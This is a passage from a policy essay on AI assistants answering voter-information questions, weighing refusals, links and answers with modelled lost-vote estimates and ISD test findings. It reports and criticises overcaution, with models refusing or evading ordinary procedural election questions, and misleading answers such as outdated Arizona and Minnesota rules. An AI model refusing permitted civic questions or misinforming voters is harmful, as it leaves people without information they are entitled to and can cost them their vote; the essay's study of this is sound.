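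Democracy Works' *What We Learned About Voter Participation in 2025* (2026) found higher turnout among people who actively used TurboVote than among those who didn't. This difference can't show how many people voted because they had good information, since people who check their registration are already more likely to vote. Stanford Impact Labs describes plans for a study that may be a better test. It would compare VoteMate, a nonpartisan assistant that uses Democracy Works data, with leading models on accuracy and on which election questions each will answer.

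ISD's position lies between blocking and answering. De la Fuente and colleagues want models to cite official sources and to express uncertainty when a rule is conditional, has changed recently or varies from place to place. This helps only if the model flags the questions it is likely to answer misleadingly. Suppose it flags a fifth of questions and gives an exact link instead of an answer to each. If those questions would have produced half of its misleading answers, the loss falls from 5,900 votes per million to about 4,200. If it flags a fifth at random, the loss is about 6,000, slightly worse than answering everything.

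Errors cluster enough to make this practical, since four of ISD's 150 questions produced at least a tenth of the outdated or inaccurate answers. If every reply carried a warning, voters couldn't tell which answers to check.

### Deadlines, new rules and small elections

Refusals do more harm as a deadline approaches. Suppose that on the last day to register, 39% of refused users fail to find the right answer in time, and half of those without it lose their vote. A flat refusal would then lead to 195,000 lost votes per million people who ask, and a refusal with an exact link to 65,000. If errors are as common as in the central case and half of them also lead to a lost vote, an ordinary answer would lead to about 30,000 lost votes per million and a checked-data answer to about 10,000. The best reply would give the deadline and link straight to the online registration form, because someone with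 a few hours left also needs to register.

Ordinary answers can be the worst option after a recent change in the law. When ISD asked how long Arizona voters have to fix a mismatched ballot signature, 7 of 12 answers were outdated or inaccurate. The same share were wrong about the documents needed for an absentee ballot in Minnesota. Many said the witness must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, although any US citizen aged 18 or over has been allowed to witness a ballot since 2024. A voter who doesn't know a registered voter or a notary might give up.

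If 7 in 12 answers misled voters and a tenth of those answers led to a lost vote, about 58,000 votes would be lost per million answers, well above the high-case loss from flat refusals.

A model that has learned only the old law has no basis for declining to answer. To make it decline, the company needs a list of rules that have changed, and with that list it can usually supply the new rule instead. If the company knows only that a rule may have changed, the assistant can give advice that is safe under either version. An Arizona voter who fixes her signature within five calendar days, by November 8, meets both the old deadline and the new one.

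Small local elections pose a different problem because the available data may not cover them. Democracy Works (2026) describes data that cover elections from federal races down to school boards, but only in jurisdictions with more than 5,000 people. De la Fuente and colleagues add that partnerships built around national elections don't solve the problem for primaries, local races and off-year elections. A village of 3,000 may have only a clerk's office and an old web page, so a chatbot is likely to guess, and a voter who searches may not do much better. The assistant can still explain the state's registration rules, which apply in the village too, but it should give the clerk's phone number instead of guessing the date of the village election.

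### When to answer, link, ask or decline

Assistants should answer when the rule is public, it applies to everyone in the voter's position, and the assistant has it from a current official source or a checked database. If the assistant found the rule only through a web search, it should link to the exact official page rather than give the voter many links to sort through.

Most voting answers depend on the state, so the assistant should ask for it if the voter hasn't given it. It needs her address only to find her polling place. But if the assistant just asks "Which state?", some people may not answer. In the Stanford Law School study of legal questions, people typed an average of 1.6 prompts. The assistant could include a link to a national voter service in the same reply, so that people who stop there can still look up the answer.

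An assistant should decline only the part of a question it can't reliably answer. Someone who moved within Ohio and missed the deadline to update her address may still be able to vote, but where she should go depends on details of the move. ISD found that models often sent such voters to the wrong polling place and exaggerated what happens to a provisional ballot cast there. (A provisional ballot is one that officials count only after confirming the voter is eligible.) The assistant could tell her that she may still be able to vote, ask where she moved from, and link to the county election office.

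Assistants need to meet a higher standard when answering questions where a mistake could lead the user to commit a crime. Several models told voters that anyone could return another person's ballot, though doing so is an offense in some states. If a misleading answer is twice as harmful as no answer, a refusal with an exact link already does less harm than an ordinary answer. Without checked data, the assistant should therefore refer users with these questions to the official page and explain why.

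The same approach works for benefits and courts. An assistant can tell the tenant about her ten-day deadline without predicting whether she will win. It can encourage someone to apply for SNAP even when it can't confirm that she qualifies. But the estimate's error rates may be too low for these subjects. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that models have less material to draw on for other civic processes, which get less official guidance and news coverage than elections.

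### What companies should publish

A company can lower its error rate by refusing more questions, or its refusal rate by guessing, so readers need both rates to tell which assistant does less harm. Suppose one assistant flatly refuses 20% of voting questions and misleads 1% of the people it answers, while another refuses none and misleads 5.9%. In the central case, the first causes about 4,600 lost votes per million and the second 5,900, so the first does less harm. If it refused 30% of questions, it would cause 6,400 and do more harm than the second.

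The most useful figures would be the share of ordinary procedural questions that the assistant refuses or evades, the share of answers that could make someone miss a required step, and the share of answers that contain everything a voter needs. Anthropic's paired test of election requests is a good start because it measures mistakes in both directions. Anthropic could add plain voter questions and check whether the answers are correct.

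Companies should report each figure separately for every major language and run the tests in the consumer app, where any election filter applies. If a test of 300 questions in one language finds no false refusals, the true rate for that language is probably below about 1%. Companies should also repeat the tests before major deadlines and announce changes like Google's switch to links.

Companies could also count how often people ask each kind of question. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic told NPR that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one week of September. Anthropic could use the same method to count questions about voter registration and how many of them Claude refused. These counts would also help lawmakers, because a rule that penalizes only wrong answers, as the first version of New York's S7263 did, makes refusals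 seem harmless.

### What election offices and benefit agencies can do

Election offices can reduce errors by improving their own web pages, since government pages made up 60% of the citations in answers to ISD's ordinary questions. De la Fuente and colleagues advise them to remove or archive old deadlines and PDFs, and to make sure that chatbots' web-reading software can open their pages. States United recommends plain language, stable web addresses and structured data markup, which adds hidden labels that identify, for example, "October 19, 2026" as the registration deadline rather than the date the page was last edited. Such labels already help search engines, and Democracy Works' *Protecting Voters in the Era of Generative AI* reports that the organization's own labeled pages support millions of search queries.

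Offices can also test chatbots themselves and report mistakes to the companies. The pattern of errors can suggest who should fix them. In Arizona, the models' scores were fairly close together, and even the best gave complete and accurate answers only 70% of the time. De la Fuente and colleagues take this as a sign that current information was hard to find, which the state can fix. In North Carolina, scores ranged from 27% to 87%, so the information was available but the weaker models failed to use it, which only their developers can fix.

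Benefit agencies and courts could publish renewal dates, filing deadlines and required forms in the same labeled format, with the date each was last checked. They should give Spanish pages the same detail as English ones and put a phone number and an accessible form on the page that answers the question. These changes would help people whether their assistant answers or refuses, because they may end up on the official page either way.
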